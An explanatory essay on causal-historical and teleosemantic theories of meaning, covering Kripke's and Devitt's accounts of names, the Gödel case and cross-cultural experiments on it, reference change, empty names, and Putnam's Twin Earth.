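# Causal-historical and teleosemantic theories of meaning: how reference and content might be fixed by natural facts

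## What a naturalistic theory of meaning must explain

Causal-historical and teleosemantic theories of meaning are two families of philosophical theory that aim to explain how words and thoughts come to be about things, without assuming anything that already has meaning. Causal-historical theories hold that a word refers to whatever is at the start of the chain of uses that led to it. Teleosemantic theories hold that a mental state or signal represents what past selection or learning gave it the function of tracking. Both families took shape in the 1970s and 1980s.

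### Content and correctness

Suppose Joan looks into her garden at dusk, sees a cat, and believes there is a cat in the garden. The next evening a small fox is in the same spot, and Joan again believes there is a cat in the garden. Her first belief is true and her second is false. The fox example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), and it is useful because Joan is in the same kind of state both times, presumably some arrangement of neurons. It is puzzling that this arrangement can be true or false, since most physical arrangements, such as puddles and kidneys, are neither.

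A representation is anything that presents the world as being a certain way, such as a belief, a perception, a sentence or a map. Its content is what it means or is about. The content of a belief is the condition under which the belief is true. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) describes this condition as a division of the possibilities into those that would verify the belief and those that would not. A representation's correctness condition is the state of the world that must obtain for it to be true or accurate, which in Joan's case is that a cat is in the garden. Misrepresentation occurs when a representation is present but its correctness condition does not obtain, as on the evening of the fox. Reference is the relation between a word or concept and what it picks out. For example, "Elvis Presley" picks out one singer, and "cat" picks out cats.

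Philosophers call this feature of thoughts and words intentionality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains as "aboutness". The term has no special connection with intending to do something. A desire for chocolate has intentionality, and so does the belief that England won the World Cup in 1966, even though the believer's neurons exist now and the match ended long ago.

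### The regress argument

A natural first answer is that physical things get their content from the people who interpret them, as words and pictures seem to. A sound is a word only because a speaker or a community gives it a meaning, so philosophers call the intentionality of words derived.

Papineau explains why interpretation cannot be the source of all content. The sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" is true if and only if Elvis did once go to Paris, and it has that truth condition because English speakers understand it that way. On the most obvious reading, understanding it that way means associating it with a mental state, the thought that Elvis once visited Paris. But that thought has a truth condition too. If it has one only because a further mental state interprets it, then that further state must already have content, which it must get from yet another state, and so on. No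 state would ever have content to pass on. Since sentences do have content, some states must have content in their own right, which philosophers call original intentionality.

The argument does not show what original intentionality consists in. It also assumes that interpreting something means having a further thought about it. Papineau disagrees, holding that a creature can interpret a signal simply by acting on it in a way that suits some circumstance. Others hold that the regress ends at consciousness. Mendelovici and Bourget's *Naturalizing intentionality* surveys theories on which a visual experience represents a shade of blue because it has a certain bluish character. Papineau replies that states with the same conscious character could in principle have represented something else, or nothing.

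Another, more deflationary option treats content as a device that observers use to make sense of a system's behaviour. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, allows that this may be all there is to content in some systems. It is less promising as a general reply to the regress, because the observers presumably need thoughts of their own.

### What "naturalistic" demands

Here, a naturalistic theory is one that tries to explain where content comes from using facts that a scientist could state without mentioning meaning. Shea requires such a theory to draw illuminating explanatory connections between content and properties that are non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative. It may therefore appeal to causes, correlations and evolutionary histories, but not to beliefs, intentions, truth, or what anyone ought to do.

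Theorists can break this constraint without noticing. A computer's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because a designer intended it to, so a theory that explained content by such functions would still rely on intentions. Similarly, the philosopher Fred Dretske's 1981 account of how one state carries information about another mentioned background knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had to modify the account before it could serve as the basis for a theory of content.

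The best-known motive for accepting the constraint comes from Jerry Fodor. He expected that the physicists' completed list of the basic properties of things might include charge and spin but would not include aboutness. Mendelovici and Bourget quote him as concluding in 1987, "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else."

Philosophers disagree about whether meaning can be explained in wholly non-semantic terms. Reductionists think it can. *Meaning, Use, and Supervenience* (Child 2019) illustrates their position with the word "red". Reductionists agree that "red" means red because we use it to mean red, but add that we can describe this use without semantic concepts, for instance through people's dispositions to produce and respond to the sound in observable circumstances. Anti-reductionists hold that any description of use rich enough to fix the meaning must rely on the concept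 of meaning.

Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, distinguishes stronger and weaker versions of naturalism about meaning, taking a speaker's dispositions as the natural facts. On the strongest version, a statement about what a speaker means is synonymous with a statement about her dispositions. On a more modest version, the statements need not be synonymous, but reflection alone can show that meaning something and having certain dispositions are the same property. On a still weaker version, these properties are identical in the way that water is H2O, which nobody could have learned by reflection. On the weakest version, meaning supervenes on dispositions, so there can be no difference in what people mean without some difference in how they are disposed to use their words.

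Gasparri (2021), in *Semantic Supervenience*, takes supervenience to be the claim that any two possible worlds with the same distribution of non-semantic properties, not just of dispositions, also have the same distribution of semantic ones. If that is right, no world could match ours in every non-semantic respect while its English speakers meant red by "blue". Many philosophers accept this without argument, and Child accepts it while rejecting reduction. Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor have argued that even this weaker claim is false, and both Child and Gasparri defend it against them.

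A naturalistic theory of meaning must do more than show that meaning supervenes on natural facts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) points out, natural facts could be paired with meanings in any number of ways, so an explanation is incomplete until it names the principle by which the facts determine the meanings. For example, if we know only that Joan's beliefs could not have differed without some natural difference, we do not yet know why one of them is about cats.

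Primitivists about meaning hold that semantic properties are irreducible. They accept that words have meanings but deny that there is a systematic account, in non-semantic terms, of the facts that give words those meanings. A primitivist can still hold that meaning supervenes on natural facts.

Stich and Laurence (1994), in *Intentionality and Naturalism*, argue that a failure of naturalism would not show meaning to be unreal. The fear that it would seems to explain some of the urgency in the literature. Pigs are real even though nobody has produced exceptionless necessary and sufficient conditions for being a pig. Stich and Laurence also warn against demanding that content depend only on a thinker's present physical make-up. An atom-for-atom copy of a Picasso is not a Picasso, because Picasso did not paint it. A property can be real and still depend on history, and both causal-historical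 and teleosemantic theorists need this to be true of content.

### Two questions and four tests

One might ask why Joan's state has any content at all, when most states of most things have none. One might also ask why it is about cats rather than foxes or the light reaching her eye. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these questions and notes that most of the debate has been about the second. Answering one may not help answer the other. For example, a rule could assign the right content to every belief but also assign content to every thermometer and tree stump.

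Philosophers judge theories of content largely by whether they allow for error, assign each representation one content rather than many, account for normativity, and extend beyond simple cases.

To allow for error, the theory must count Joan's second belief as false. But if the content of a state is whatever causes it, then the fox is one of the causes, the content becomes *a cat or a small fox*, and Joan's belief is true. This difficulty is known as the disjunction problem. Many philosophers think a state that could not misrepresent would not be a representation.

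A naturalistic theory must explain why a state has one particular content, because natural relations tend to connect the state with too many things. The oldest example is resemblance. A picture of a man walking up a hill equally resembles a man walking backwards down it, but a thought about one is not a thought about the other. Correlation raises the same problem. Shea describes an internal state that correlates roughly with predators and more tightly with a pattern of shadow on the retina. Predators are the more plausible content, so a theorist cannot simply choose the strongest correlation. A theory must also solve this problem before it can explain error, because whether a state is mistaken depends on what it represents.

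Philosophers use "normativity" both for being correct or incorrect and for being what someone ought to do. Boghossian, in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, shows the difference with an example from Saul Kripke, whose 1982 book on Wittgenstein made the normativity of meaning a central topic. If I mean addition by "+", then it is correct for me to say "68 + 57 = 125". It does not follow that I ought to say it, because if I want to mislead my audience, I ought to say something else. It may also be that a person with misleading evidence ought to form a false belief, and Joan, in poor light, may be such a person.

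Philosophers in this debate agree that meaningful expressions have correctness conditions. They disagree about semantic normativity, the thesis that meaning something entails facts about what one ought to do, and about whether correctness is itself normative. Boghossian regards it as normative in a thin sense, because it appeals to a standard, while others say that "correct" merely sorts uses of a word into true and false. Teleosemanticists generally account only for standards. For example, a damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, so it falls short of a standard, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to do anything. Whether such an account is enough depends on whether meaning involves an "ought".

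A cat in plain view is about the easiest case for a theory of meaning to cover. People also think about Pegasus, about events that have not happened yet, and about an addition function defined for numbers too large for anyone to process. Shea notes that words, pictures and other thoughts frequently trigger even ordinary concepts when the object is absent. An explanation of how an animal detects what is in front of it may therefore cover only a small part of human thought.

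### Words, thoughts and the two families

Words and thoughts may not get their content through the same mechanism. Shea assumes, following Paul Grice and David Lewis, that what sentences mean depends at least partly on the thoughts of the people who use them. If so, a naturalistic account cannot begin with public language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* makes the same point: explaining words by mental states is only a first step if the goal is to explain representation in non-representational terms. Infants and many animals also appear to have beliefs without words. A theory need not explain thoughts first, however, and Ruth Millikan and Brian Skyrms have both tried to derive the content of utterances directly from the behaviour of speakers and listeners.

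People also acquire words differently from thoughts. A speaker can pick up a name from a stranger and use it to refer to someone she has never met and knows almost nothing about. She cannot pick up a brain state in the same way, though she may inherit or learn the capacity to form it.

Causal-historical theories start from this social side of language. Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed them against the view that we refer to a thing by having in mind a description that fits it alone. People often know too little to supply such a description, or have false beliefs about the thing. Someone who wrongly thinks that tomatoes are not fruit still refers to tomatoes. In these theories, reference begins with a dubbing, in which someone attaches a word to a thing or a sample, by pointing or by description. Others can then refer with the word because they picked it up from people who already use it,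 which philosophers call reference borrowing. The account easily accommodates ignorance and error. However, the people who do the dubbing and borrowing already have thoughts and intentions, so the account by itself explains how words acquire and keep their reference but not original intentionality. Mendelovici and Bourget see only a short step from this account to the idea that causal connections might also fix the content of thoughts.

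Teleosemantic theories start from organisms and rely on selected-effect functions, which are the effects of past items that explain why items of that type were kept or copied. Papineau uses the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Papineau holds that the eagle call represents eagles because looking up is the response that suits an eagle. If a low-flying aeroplane sets off the call, it still represents eagles and is therefore false. He extends this account to states inside a single monkey's brain, which the visual system produces and the motor system uses. Other teleosemanticists give more weight to the information a state has the function of carrying, and the two approaches can assign different contents to the same signal.

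## How names keep their bearers: dubbing, borrowing and the chain of use

Until about 1970 most philosophers thought that a description in the speaker's mind links a name to its bearer. Kripke and Keith Donnellan then argued that the link is historical, and that speakers may know almost nothing about it.

### The description theory and its problems

According to the description theory, competent speakers associate a description with every name, and the name refers to whatever uniquely fits that description. If Joan thinks of Socrates as the Greek philosopher who drank hemlock, her word "Socrates" refers to whichever Greek philosopher drank hemlock. The theory derives from remarks by Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, although Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference* (2020), notes that scholars dispute whether either held it in this form. In the 1950s John Searle and Peter Strawson proposed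 a looser version, in which speakers associate a name with a cluster of descriptions and the name refers to whatever fits enough of them.

The theory is appealing partly because it explains how two names for one thing can seem to differ in meaning. Someone can believe that Hesperus is a planet without believing that Phosphorus is, even though both names refer to Venus, because she associates different descriptions with them.

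Some descriptivists hold that a description gives a name's meaning, others only that it determines the name's reference. Kripke's modal argument targets the claim about meaning. Aristotle might have died as a child and never taught Alexander the Great. In that situation "the teacher of Alexander" would pick out somebody else or nobody, but "Aristotle", as we use it, still picks out Aristotle. Kripke calls a term rigid if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. Names are rigid and ordinary descriptions are not, so a name cannot be synonymous with an ordinary description. A descriptivist might switch to "the actual teacher of Alexander", which is rigid. Soames, in *Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference*, replies that this gets people's beliefs wrong. A person in another possible world could believe that Aristotle was wise without having any belief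 about who taught Alexander in our world.

Kripke's arguments from ignorance and error threaten both versions of the theory. Many people know of Cicero only that he was a Roman, and of Richard Feynman only that he was a physicist. Thousands of people fit these descriptions, yet the speakers still refer to Cicero and to Feynman. Other speakers have a description that fits the wrong person. If someone's only belief about Columbus is that he was the first European in America, her description fits some forgotten Viking. It seems clear that she has a false belief about Columbus, not a true one about the Viking. Searle's and Strawson's clusters of descriptions do not help, since the mistaken description may be all she has. Soames adds the case of someone who knows only that Cicero denounced Catiline and that Catiline is the man Cicero denounced. Each description identifies its man only if the other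 name already refers to someone, so the two descriptions cannot fix the reference of both names.

Devitt, in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity* (2021), considers this about as close to a knock-down argument as philosophy offers. He emphasises that the cases are ordinary. A philosopher who rejected the judgements about them would have to say that many names, as most people use them, fail to refer to what they should.

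Kripke's best-known case is more fanciful. Suppose an ordinary speaker has heard only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, a famous result about the limits of formal proof. But suppose a man named Schmidt actually did the work, his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript, and everyone has since credited Gödel with the proof. Schmidt is the only person who fits the speaker's description. If the description theory is right, the speaker refers to Schmidt when he says "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", and what he says is true. Kripke thinks the speaker is plainly talking about Gödel and saying something false.

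This case isolates the role of the description because the description picks out exactly one man, and he is not the name's bearer. With Feynman, a descriptivist could object that the speaker's description is too thin to pick anyone out. The mathematician Giuseppe Peano provides a less dramatic, real example. Most people who have heard of him believe that he was the first to formulate the standard axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind was, as Peano himself acknowledged. People who make this mistake are still talking about Peano.

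### Dubbing, borrowing and later use

Kripke's alternative begins with a dubbing. Parents name their baby, or someone points at a ship and gives it a name. The namer can usually see the thing, but can also pick it out by a description, as when the police decide to call whoever committed certain murders "Jack the Ripper". Kripke insists that even then the description only fixes what the name refers to and does not become its meaning, so later users of the name need never hear the description.

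The parents then talk about the child to their friends, who talk to others, and each listener borrows the name's reference from the person she hears it from. She need not be able to recognise or describe the child, but Kripke requires that she intend, when she learns the name, to use it with the same reference as her source. He imagines hearing the name "Napoleon" and deciding that it would suit his pet aardvark. His use of the name is caused by other people's talk about the French emperor, but he does not intend to keep their reference, so he has in effect dubbed the aardvark.

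After that, the borrower can use the name even if she has forgotten who she got it from, or that she got it from anyone. Devitt complains that many philosophers, including Searle, misread Kripke as requiring that on every later occasion the speaker intends to refer to whatever her source referred to. Each use would then involve a description, such as "the person I heard about from my teacher", and the old problems of ignorance would return for people who have forgotten their teachers. Devitt thinks it is enough that the ability the speaker exercises has the right causal history. Raatikainen suspects that a borrower needs no particular intention even when she learns the name, as long as she roughly understands how names work and does not decide to start a new use of it.

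On this account, a speaker can be wrong about a name's bearer because her beliefs about the bearer do not fix the reference. "Peano first formulated the axioms" is about Peano because the speaker's use of the name traces back to him, and it is false because someone else formulated them first. However mistaken she is about Peano, she has still said something false about him rather than something true about that other person.

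A causal theory has to specify which causal chain determines what a name refers to, because a name does not refer to whatever causes someone to utter it. A friend's question may cause Joan to say "Aristotle", but she does not refer to the question. Bianchi (2020), in *Reference and Causal Chains*, points out that every utterance of a name is at the end of many causal chains, one of which starts with the speaker herself.

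Kripke and Donnellan disagree about what determines a name's reference on a given use, although philosophers often treat their views as one. For Kripke, it is the chain of communication running through earlier uses of the same name. For Donnellan, as Bianchi reconstructs his view, a name refers to the thing the speaker has in mind, provided that her having it in mind helps to explain why she produced the name. On this account, speakers fix reference afresh each time rather than borrowing it, and other people's talk matters only as one way for a speaker to come to have something in mind.

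The two accounts usually give the same answer, but Kripke described a case that seems to divide them. Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other says that he is raking the leaves. They say this because they saw Smith, so on Donnellan's account they plausibly refer to Smith. Kripke says that the name "Jones" refers only to Jones, even when they use it. He calls this semantic reference. In his view, they refer to Smith only in the sense of speaker's reference, which depends on whom they want to talk about at that moment. The distinction seems hard to do without, since the speakers would withdraw their remarks if they learned who the man was. It also turned out to matter for the experiments on Gödel and Schmidt.

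David Lewis and other descriptivists responded by building Kripke's chain into the description. They proposed that speakers associate a name with a description such as "the thing at the origin of the chain that led to my use of this word". This theory, called causal descriptivism, agrees with Kripke's about Feynman and Gödel. Devitt objects that it requires ordinary speakers to know which relation links names to their bearers, when even specialists disagree about this. He also argues that if a name stands in that relation to its bearer, the description adds nothing, because the relation is enough to explain the reference.

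### Names that change their bearers

Kripke said he was offering a better picture of reference, not a theory. He did not try to state conditions that would guarantee that a name refers to a given thing. In 1973, Gareth Evans showed why such conditions would be hard to state.

Evans's most famous example is "Madagascar". The name, or some earlier form of it, originally belonged to a part of the African mainland. Marco Polo, or somebody like him, applied it to the island, wrongly believing that he was following local usage. Today it refers to the island, yet nobody deliberately gave the name a new bearer, as Kripke did with his aardvark. At every step people intended to use the name as their sources had, and if that were enough to preserve reference, "Madagascar" would still refer to part of the mainland. Evans also imagined two babies whose mothers name them shortly before a nurse accidentally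 swaps them. One grows up known to everyone as "Jack", although it was the other baby who was given that name.

Michael Dummett used such shifts to press a dilemma, which Noonan sets out in *The Problem of Reference Change*. If each link in the chain requires only an intention to preserve reference, then "Madagascar" shows that the chain is not sufficient to preserve it. If each link requires that the intention succeed, the account is correct but trivial. If Joan refers to what her teacher referred to, and her teacher referred to what his teacher referred to, then they all refer to the same thing, whether or not a causal chain connects them.

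Kripke replied that speakers can pass on more than one intention. A sailor who uses "Madagascar" intends to use the name as others do, and also intends to talk about the island in front of him. He assumes that both intentions pick out the same place. If he and his companions keep talking about the island, the intention to refer to it becomes habitual and eventually overrides the link to the mainland. This account of the shift is believable, but it doesn't specify when the newer intention becomes strong enough to override the older link, and Kripke acknowledged that it was vague. Noonan argues that Kripke hardly needed to say more if he only wanted to refute the description theory. But someone who wants to explain what reference consists in does need to say more.

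Evans did not think that the chain of use fixes what a name refers to. In another of his examples, a man overhears a pub conversation about somebody called "Louis", who happens to be Louis XIII of France, and joins in. Evans agrees that the man is then referring to the king. Years later, the man has forgotten the conversation and mistakenly associates the name "Louis" with a basketball player. His use of the name still descends from the conversation in the pub, but Evans doubts that he is in any interesting sense speaking of the king, since that would make reference an ability that nobody could lose once they had acquired it.

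In Evans's own theory, people who use a name share a body of beliefs, and the name refers to the dominant causal source of those beliefs. The beliefs may be false, as when a man who was never a general is the source of stories about a great general. But they have to come from him, so the name would not refer to a stranger on another planet who happened to fit the stories better. The theory gives the right result for "Madagascar", since nearly everything people now believe about Madagascar comes from the island, by way of travellers and maps. It also gives the right result for the swapped babies.

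Evans's theory shares some of descriptivism's difficulties. It is unclear how to weigh one source of information against another. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist has little to weigh, so the theory must rely on what the whole community believes. Noonan doubts that the theory is distinct from descriptivism, and concludes that those who reject descriptivism have no obvious solution to the problem of reference change.

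Devitt's 1981 book *Designation* contains a repair that stays closer to Kripke. Devitt calls the causal link between a name and a perceived object a grounding, and argues that a dubbing is only the first of many. When friends greet a man by name, or a sailor says "That's Madagascar" while looking at the coast, they ground the name again. A name in regular use therefore has many chains leading back to its bearer. If people begin to ground it in something else, the name will at first be tied to both, but the new groundings will eventually far outnumber the old. Thousands of people have used "Jack" while looking at the man they know as Jack, whereas only a few used it while looking at the other baby in the cradle.

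On both repairs, a single event at the start no longer fixes a name's reference for good. Both also imply that during the change the name may have no definite referent. Devitt accepts this and says that such a name partially refers to each thing. He is probably right about a sailor in the early days of the mistake, who was in some sense talking about both places.

### Names with no bearer

"Santa Claus" and "Vulcan" pose a different problem. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier posited a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which became known as Vulcan, but no such planet exists. If a name refers to whatever stands at the origin of its chain, what happens when nothing suitable is there, and how can "Vulcan does not exist" be true when the name has nothing to refer to?

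Descriptivists can say that the sentence is true if nothing fits the description, but this is wrong about some cases. Kripke discusses the prophet Jonah, whom the Bible describes as having spent three days inside a big fish. Presumably nobody did that, but Jonah may still have existed, because the story may be a legend that grew up around a real man. Whether he existed depends on where the story came from.

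Donnellan turned this thought into a rule in his 1974 paper "Speaking of Nothing". When a child says that Santa Claus is coming tonight, we can trace her use of the name back to her parents, then to people who told the story before them, and eventually to a fiction rather than a person anyone was talking about. Donnellan calls this a block. His rule is that "Santa Claus does not exist" is true if and only if the history of the name ends in a block. For "Vulcan" the block is Le Verrier's mistaken hypothesis. If there was a real Jonah, the history of his name does not end in a block, even if the stories about him are false.

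The rule states when such sentences are true, but not what someone who says them means or believes. A person who denies that Vulcan exists seems to believe more than that a word has a certain history. The rule also requires us to tell a block from an ordinary link. Stories about Santa Claus go back causally to a real bishop, St Nicholas, and Kripke mentions the name as one that has passed from something real to something fictional. To count this history as blocked, we need to be able to say that people at some stage stopped talking about the bishop, which is the same problem that "Madagascar" raised, with a fictional character in place of the island.

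### Is the account naturalistic?

Kripke's picture seems to fail the naturalist's test twice. The borrower must intend to use the name with the same reference as her source, and this intention has content that itself includes reference. The person doing the dubbing must also intend to name the baby and not its blanket. Kripke did not try to avoid this, and said that his account does not eliminate the notion of reference and that doing so may be impossible.

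A naturalist could accept this and hope to explain the intentions later, as part of a theory of thought. One difficulty is that thoughts about distant people often seem to depend on names. Soames observes that a chain of use can partly determine what a speaker believes. Joan seems able to believe that Feynman was a physicist only because she has picked up his name. So we cannot explain her use of the name by a thought about Feynman she already had. When she borrowed the name, her intention must have been one she could form without being able to think about him, such as the intention to use this word as her teacher does.

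Devitt has tried harder than anyone else to remove the remaining content. At the start of the chain, he replaces the act of pointing or describing with a causal relation, in which a person perceives the object and attends to it. His account of borrowing is more "brute-causal" and less intellectual than Kripke's. Hearing her teacher say "Feynman" gives Joan an ability to use the name, and that ability is linked to Feynman through her teacher's ability.

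This is progress, but it does not make the theory wholly causal. According to Raatikainen, Devitt grants that a causal connection alone is not enough for borrowing. The hearer must also understand that the speaker is using the sound as a name, which a worm could not do. Devitt and his co-author Kim Sterelny also concede that whoever introduces a name needs some general concept such as *animal*. Someone who looks at a cat also sees its fur and one side of its body, and something must determine that she names the cat rather than one of these. This is the qua problem, which is more serious for words like "cat" and "gold". Bianchi also complains that Devitt's early work mixes Donnellan's account with Kripke's, because it also says that a name refers to the object the speaker has in mind.

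Even so, the causal account leaves a theory of thought with much less to explain. Descriptivism requires every speaker who uses the name "Feynman" to have a thought that singles him out, while Devitt's account requires only that a few people have perceived him and that the many others have a general understanding of names.

Joseph Almog raised a more radical doubt in 1984, when he pointed out that words other than names have causal histories too. English speakers use "I" as they do because they learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to whoever began the practice. Yet "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and no one thinks its history determines who that is. On Almog's view the chain only explains how a word came to have its meaning, and leaves open whether that meaning is a description, an object or a rule. British drivers also keep to the left because they learned to from earlier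 drivers, in a chain that goes back to the first people who did so, but that does not give us a causal theory of which side to drive on. Such chains may only reflect how people learn conventions.

The argument does show that the mere existence of a chain proves little about reference. If a dubbing sets up a convention that pairs "Feynman" with Feynman, the chain explains how someone who never met him came to take part in that convention, but not what it is for a convention to pair a word with a man. Still, the chain account is not a trivial reply to the description theory. Descriptivists also accept that people learn names from each other, but they think that people must acquire an identifying description along the way, and the cases of ignorance and error suggest that they do not.

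### Experiments on the Gödel case

Kripke expected his readers to agree that the speaker in his story refers to Gödel. Most philosophers did, including many of his opponents. In *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) asked whether other people would agree. Earlier work in psychology had suggested that Westerners rely more on causes when they classify things, and East Asians more on similarity. The researchers therefore predicted that Westerners would be more likely than East Asians to agree with Kripke.

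They tested 31 Western students at Rutgers University in New Jersey and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, all in English. Each student read two stories modelled on the Gödel case and two modelled on the Jonah case. In one of the Gödel stories, John has learned only that Gödel proved the incompleteness theorem, which Schmidt in fact proved. The students were asked whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who really discovered the theorem or the person who took the manuscript and claimed the credit. Each causal-historical answer scored one point, so the maximum for each pair of stories was two.

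On the Gödel stories, the American students scored 1.13 on average and the Hong Kong students 0.63, a statistically significant difference of about 0.6 of a standard deviation. On the Jonah stories, the Americans averaged 1.23 and the Hong Kong students 1.32, which was not a significant difference. Machery and colleagues suggested that the Jonah stories may have been too long and complicated, or that students in both places were reluctant to conclude that a speaker was talking about no one. They also noted that their results did not establish that attitudes to causation explained the Gödel difference. The Americans gave Kripke's answer only a little more than half the time.

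Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood argued in 2011 that the question was ambiguous, because a reader might answer from John's point of view or from the narrator's. John would say that he is talking about whoever proved the theorem, as he has no idea that this might not be Gödel. A reader who adopts his perspective could therefore choose Schmidt without believing that the name refers to Schmidt. Sytsma and Livengood reworded the question to ask whom the reader would take John to be talking about, and made clear which facts John did not know. Sytsma and other colleagues later put versions of the question to American and Japanese participants.

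The most comprehensive evidence comes from *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names* (van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 13 studies with 4,691 participants. The table gives its estimates of how often people chose the causal-historical answer. The ratios differ from those you would get by dividing the percentages because they are based only on stories given to both groups.

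| Stories and wording | Westerners | East Asians | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel stories, original design | 55% | 36% | 1.36 (1.20–1.54) |
| Gödel stories, clarified question | 66% | 39% | 1.31 (1.17–1.47) |
| All stories and wordings | 58% | 50% | 1.18 (1.09–1.27) |

The clarified question raised the Western figure considerably, so Sytsma and Livengood were right that the wording mattered, but the groups still differed. In *Individual and Cross-Cultural Differences in Semantic Intuitions*, Beebe and Undercoffer (2016) also found differences after controlling for the reader's perspective and other possible distortions. In *What is in a name*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) asked English- and Chinese-speaking children and adults to judge whether statements about such stories were true. The difference was already present at age seven, so it cannot be due to a university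 education.

The size of the effect varies widely between studies. Van Dongen and colleagues estimate that the ratio in a new study of the original Gödel stories could fall anywhere from 1.03, which is almost no difference, to 1.80. They are therefore not surprised that one direct replication, with 181 participants and a Western group from the Netherlands, failed. FORRT's *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this failure and one mixed result.

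The mixed result is the more informative of the two. In *Kripkeans of the world, unite!*, Islam and Baggio (2020) tested 75 people from Norway and Bangladesh in English, and another 60 in their native languages. They found the same kind of cultural difference, but also examined the participants who did not give Kripke's answer. Nearly all of them responded as if they were thinking about speaker's reference (whom John wants to talk about) rather than as if a description fixed the name's reference. If this is right, people in different cultures may be answering different questions, both of which Kripke's account allows for. However, the samples were small and Bangladesh is not in East Asia, so the finding may not hold in Hong Kong or Japan.

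Even the causal-historical answer is difficult to interpret. Ding and Liu (2022), in *Kripke's Gödel case*, argue that people may associate a name with a social fact, such as being the person everyone credits with the theorem. Gödel fits that description and Schmidt does not, so someone who chooses Gödel may still be a descriptivist. From their own experiment, Ding and Liu conclude that there are more East Asian descriptivists than Machery and colleagues had supposed. A causal descriptivist such as Lewis would also choose Gödel. Language may also affect the results, because Chinese and Japanese have no articles like "the", which can make the answers ambiguous in translation. Two experiments that removed this ambiguity suggested that Japanese speakers may not differ from English speakers.

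The cultural difference also seems limited to stories like Gödel's. In five recent online studies with more than 2,000 Mandarin speakers, the Gödel case again produced a robust difference from English speakers, but the Jonah case and Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth case, which concerns the word "water", did not do so consistently. Participants also gave similar patterns of answers about invented words for tools and games, where few philosophers would expect the same theory to apply. This suggests that the method may not measure what people's words refer to.

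Machery and colleagues criticised the practice of choosing a theory of reference because it matches philosophers' judgements about imaginary cases, but they did not claim to have refuted Kripke. If those judgements vary, it is unclear whose should count. Devitt replies that the Gödel case was never the main evidence, because the argument from ignorance and error rests on people who know little about Cicero or are wrong about Columbus, and the Gödel and Jonah stories do not test those cases. He adds that judgements about reference are only indirect evidence, and that it is better to study how people use names. He thinks experiments on usage, including one he ran with Nicolas Porot, have confirmed the judgements about ordinary cases. In response to an earlier version of his criticisms, Machery, Mallon and colleagues said that most missed their point, which concerned philosophers who use a theory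 of reference as a premise in arguments about other things.

Devitt's reply seems right about the description theory, since a cultural difference over Gödel and Schmidt gives no reason to think that someone who knows only that Cicero was a Roman fails to refer to him. The reply is less helpful for choosing between Kripke's theory and its close rivals. Causal descriptivists and followers of Evans can also explain how such a speaker refers to Cicero, and philosophers have mostly tried to decide between these theories with unusual cases, where judgements are least reliable.

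## How samples fix what a kind word applies to

A chain of use can link "Feynman" to one man because somebody once met him. But the people who introduced the word "gold" handled only a few nuggets, and the word also applies to ore that is still underground and to gold on planets no one will visit. Kripke and Putnam both treated the nuggets as samples, so that the word applies to whatever is of the same kind as the samples. This account depends on what makes something the same kind, which is hard to specify.

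### Twin Earth

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain a compound with a long formula, shortened to XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and Twin Earth's English speakers call it "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet knows the chemical formula of the local liquid. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has a double on Twin Earth with the same feelings, the same inner monologue and matching beliefs about what they call "water".

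Putnam judged that Oscar's word applied to H2O and his double's to XYZ, although neither man could have told the liquids apart. If Oscar had called a glass of XYZ "water", he would have been wrong. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) describes Putnam's judgement as standard among philosophers of language, and as one reason many of them gave up description theories of kind words. The two men associate the same description with "water", so the description cannot explain why their words apply to different liquids.

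Human bodies are largely water, so the two men cannot be exact physical duplicates. Putnam avoids this distraction in another version, where Twin Earth's pots and pans are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminium". Ordinary speakers on both planets could be exactly alike and still mean different metals by the word.

His explanation of the water case amounts to this rule:

*Something is water if and only if it bears the same-liquid relation to most of the stuff that people around here have called "water".*

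Two liquids stand in this relation if they share their important physical properties, usually what they are made of. Speakers need not know what those properties are. The word "most" allows for occasional mistakes, such as calling a glass of gin water. Because of "around here", what "water" refers to depends on the speaker's surroundings, a little as what "I" refers to depends on who is speaking. Putnam also applied the rule to imaginary situations, always using our own samples as the standard. If our samples are H2O, then nothing else could have been water, even though chemists had to discover that water is H2O.

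The rule also needs a fallback, since samples do not always share a hidden structure. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people call both jade. Putnam thought that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water.

Putnam admitted that which properties are important depends on people's interests. A chemist may want "water" to exclude what is in Lake Michigan, while a swimmer will not. Raatikainen, in *Indeterminacy and reference*, accepts that everyday kind words can be vaguer than scientific ones, so that it may be unsettled, for example, whether heavy water counts as water. But he thinks a liquid containing neither hydrogen nor oxygen clearly does not, which is enough for Putnam's argument.

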